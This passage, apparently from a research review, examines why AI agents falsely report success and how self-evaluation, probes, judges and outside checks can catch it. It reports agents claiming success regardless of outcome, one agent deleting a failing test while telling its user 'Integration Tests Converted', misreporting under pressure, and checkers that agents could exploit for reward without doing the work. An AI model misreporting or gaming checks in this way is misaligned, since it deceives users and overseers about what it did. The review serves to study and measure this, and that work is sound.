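A model can falsely report success without having misjudged its work. It may have recognised the failure but learned that reporting success earns more reward, or it may end every task with a claim of success without assessing anything. Two of the agent designs in Advani's data recorded "success" when they finished, whatever the result.

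A model that misreports its results may still rank its own candidate actions well, because choosing a command doesn't require it to report a failure. Such a model needs different training or different prompts, whereas better evidence or a stronger judge would help a model that can't detect its mistakes.

Some errors clearly come from poor judgement. In assay's *Agent Refactor Reporting*, agents verified a finished code rewrite that was missing one of the original checks. When the code had only moved and the old and new versions appeared side by side, agents restored the check in all 36 sessions. In a 2,782-line rewrite, they restored it in 8 of 74. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single flawed proof to approve. In some runs, the model restated the flawed step correctly without noting the change, then certified the proof. It may have recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the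 one it was given.

In other cases, the agent had the right information but reported something else. One agent in Zhang's study deleted a failing test and noted this in its reasoning, but it told the user "Integration Tests Converted". Transluce's rubric counts a claim as overselling only if the agent could easily have given an accurate report.

An earlier correct judgement is weaker evidence, because an agent can lose track of it. In one *SaaS-Bench* (2026) example, Claude Opus 4.6 noticed at step 124 of 210 that a bill had the wrong date and planned to correct it. It later claimed success, but the task failed its final check. The model may have forgotten the error or wrongly believed it had fixed it.

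Researchers can separate the explanations by making the failure obvious. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) uses 100 tasks in which a tool visibly fails, for example because a file is missing. Some prompts are neutral, while others add pressure, such as urgency or a request to conceal the failure. If a model reports honestly under neutral prompts and falsely under pressure, inability is a poor explanation. However, the neutral and pressure prompts come with different tasks, which could also explain a difference. A cleaner test would give the model the same transcript twice, asking it once to report to its user and once to audit the work as if someone else had done it.

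Another approach is to train a probe, which is a simple classifier, on the model's internal activity. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) used probes to predict whether an agent's code was fully correct, with an AUROC of up to 0.83. If a probe detects a failure while the agent reports success, the model's internal activity contained relevant information that the agent's report left out.

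That would still not show that the model used this information or meant to hide it. A probe may also pick up superficial features of the code. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) guards against this by testing probes on types of error absent from their training data. The probe's advantage may nearly disappear when researchers question the model more carefully. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026), probes rated a vulnerable function as riskier than its repaired version 61% to 67% of the time, only slightly better than asking the model to reason before answering.

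These cases suggest that both explanations apply, sometimes to the same model. OverclaimBench offers some evidence that models are disposed to misreport, since more capable models in the Claude and GPT families were no more likely to disclose that their reviews were incomplete.

### Capability scores with and without a selector

A score from one sampled action per step can understate how well an agent could do with better selection among the actions it generates. TMAX-9B, for example, rose from 50% to 68% with a stronger selector. However, a score with an expert selector can overstate how well the agent does alone.

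The score without outside help matters most to a company that wants to leave an agent unattended. A score with an expert selector is also relevant to an evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help someone attack a computer system, because attackers may be experts. Evaluators can serve both readers by reporting six things.

| What to report | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|
| Unaided success, with one action per step | How the agent performs in ordinary use |
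| Self-selected success | What the same model achieves with more computation but no outside knowledge |
| Success with an outside selector | What the model's candidates make possible when something else chooses |
| N, the number of candidates per step | How much choice the selector had |
| Cost in tokens, time and human hours | Whether the gain is worth paying for |
| What the selector knew | How much of the solution could have come from outside the model |

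The selector's knowledge is the easiest of these to overlook. A selector may see only what the agent sees, or may also have specialist training, the hidden tests or the full solution. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" when an agent gets information it would not have in real use, such as a later version of the code that already contains the fix. A selector who has read the solution can have the same effect, even if the agent never sees it.

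Consistency across repeated runs also matters. If an agent solves a task 70% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (pass@5) but only a 17% chance of succeeding in all five. Rabanser and colleagues found a substantial gap between these two measures in practice.

Token counts should include the rejected candidates and the selector's judgements, which increased token use several-fold in Bhandari and colleagues' tests. A fair comparison would give the unaided agent a similar number of tokens, perhaps for longer reasoning.

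Published scores often lack such details. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complains that companies release results with very little information about the agent software, prompts or sampling strategy. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues for "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The audit trail would include checks for leaked solutions and for hidden requirements in the tests.

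### When self-evaluation is enough

Self-evaluation costs less than human review, and an agent can use it before acting, when there is no result to check yet. Kang and colleagues' tests of pairwise self-ranking suggest that it is often better than chance, and training can improve it further.

Even imperfect evaluation can help people decide what to check. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims in agents' reports by comparing them with the records of the work. It found 59.7% of them when given a simple request and 87.0% when given a detailed guide to common kinds of false claim. With the guide, 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

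These figures imply that about a fifth of the claims were unfaithful. Out of 1,000 claims, the guided model would flag about 196, of which 178 would be unfaithful, and it would miss another 27 unfaithful claims. A person who checked 196 claims at random would find only about 40 unfaithful ones.

Outside checks matter most where an agent's judgement and its work could share the same error, but they can also fail. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for a popular set of software repair tasks. The new tests rejected 19.8% of the 11,041 repairs that the original tests had accepted, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. *ProbeAgent* (2026) reviewed automatic checkers in 1,451 rounds of development and found that in 565 of them, an agent could have earned the reward without doing the intended work.

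Using another language model as the judge doesn't solve the problem if confident wording sways its judgments. Advani tested five models as judges of completed customer-service runs, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 at separating false claims of success from true ones. A simple word-frequency classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.83. Where possible, a check should examine the database or files directly, as the simulated customers could in the telecoms tasks.

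How much checking an agent needs depends on what happens after a mistake. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work, but unacceptable when it works unsupervised. The amount of checking needed may also vary within a single task. The agent's own ranking is usually enough for choosing which file to read next, but a person or a separate system should check the action before the agent deletes a database or sends a payment.
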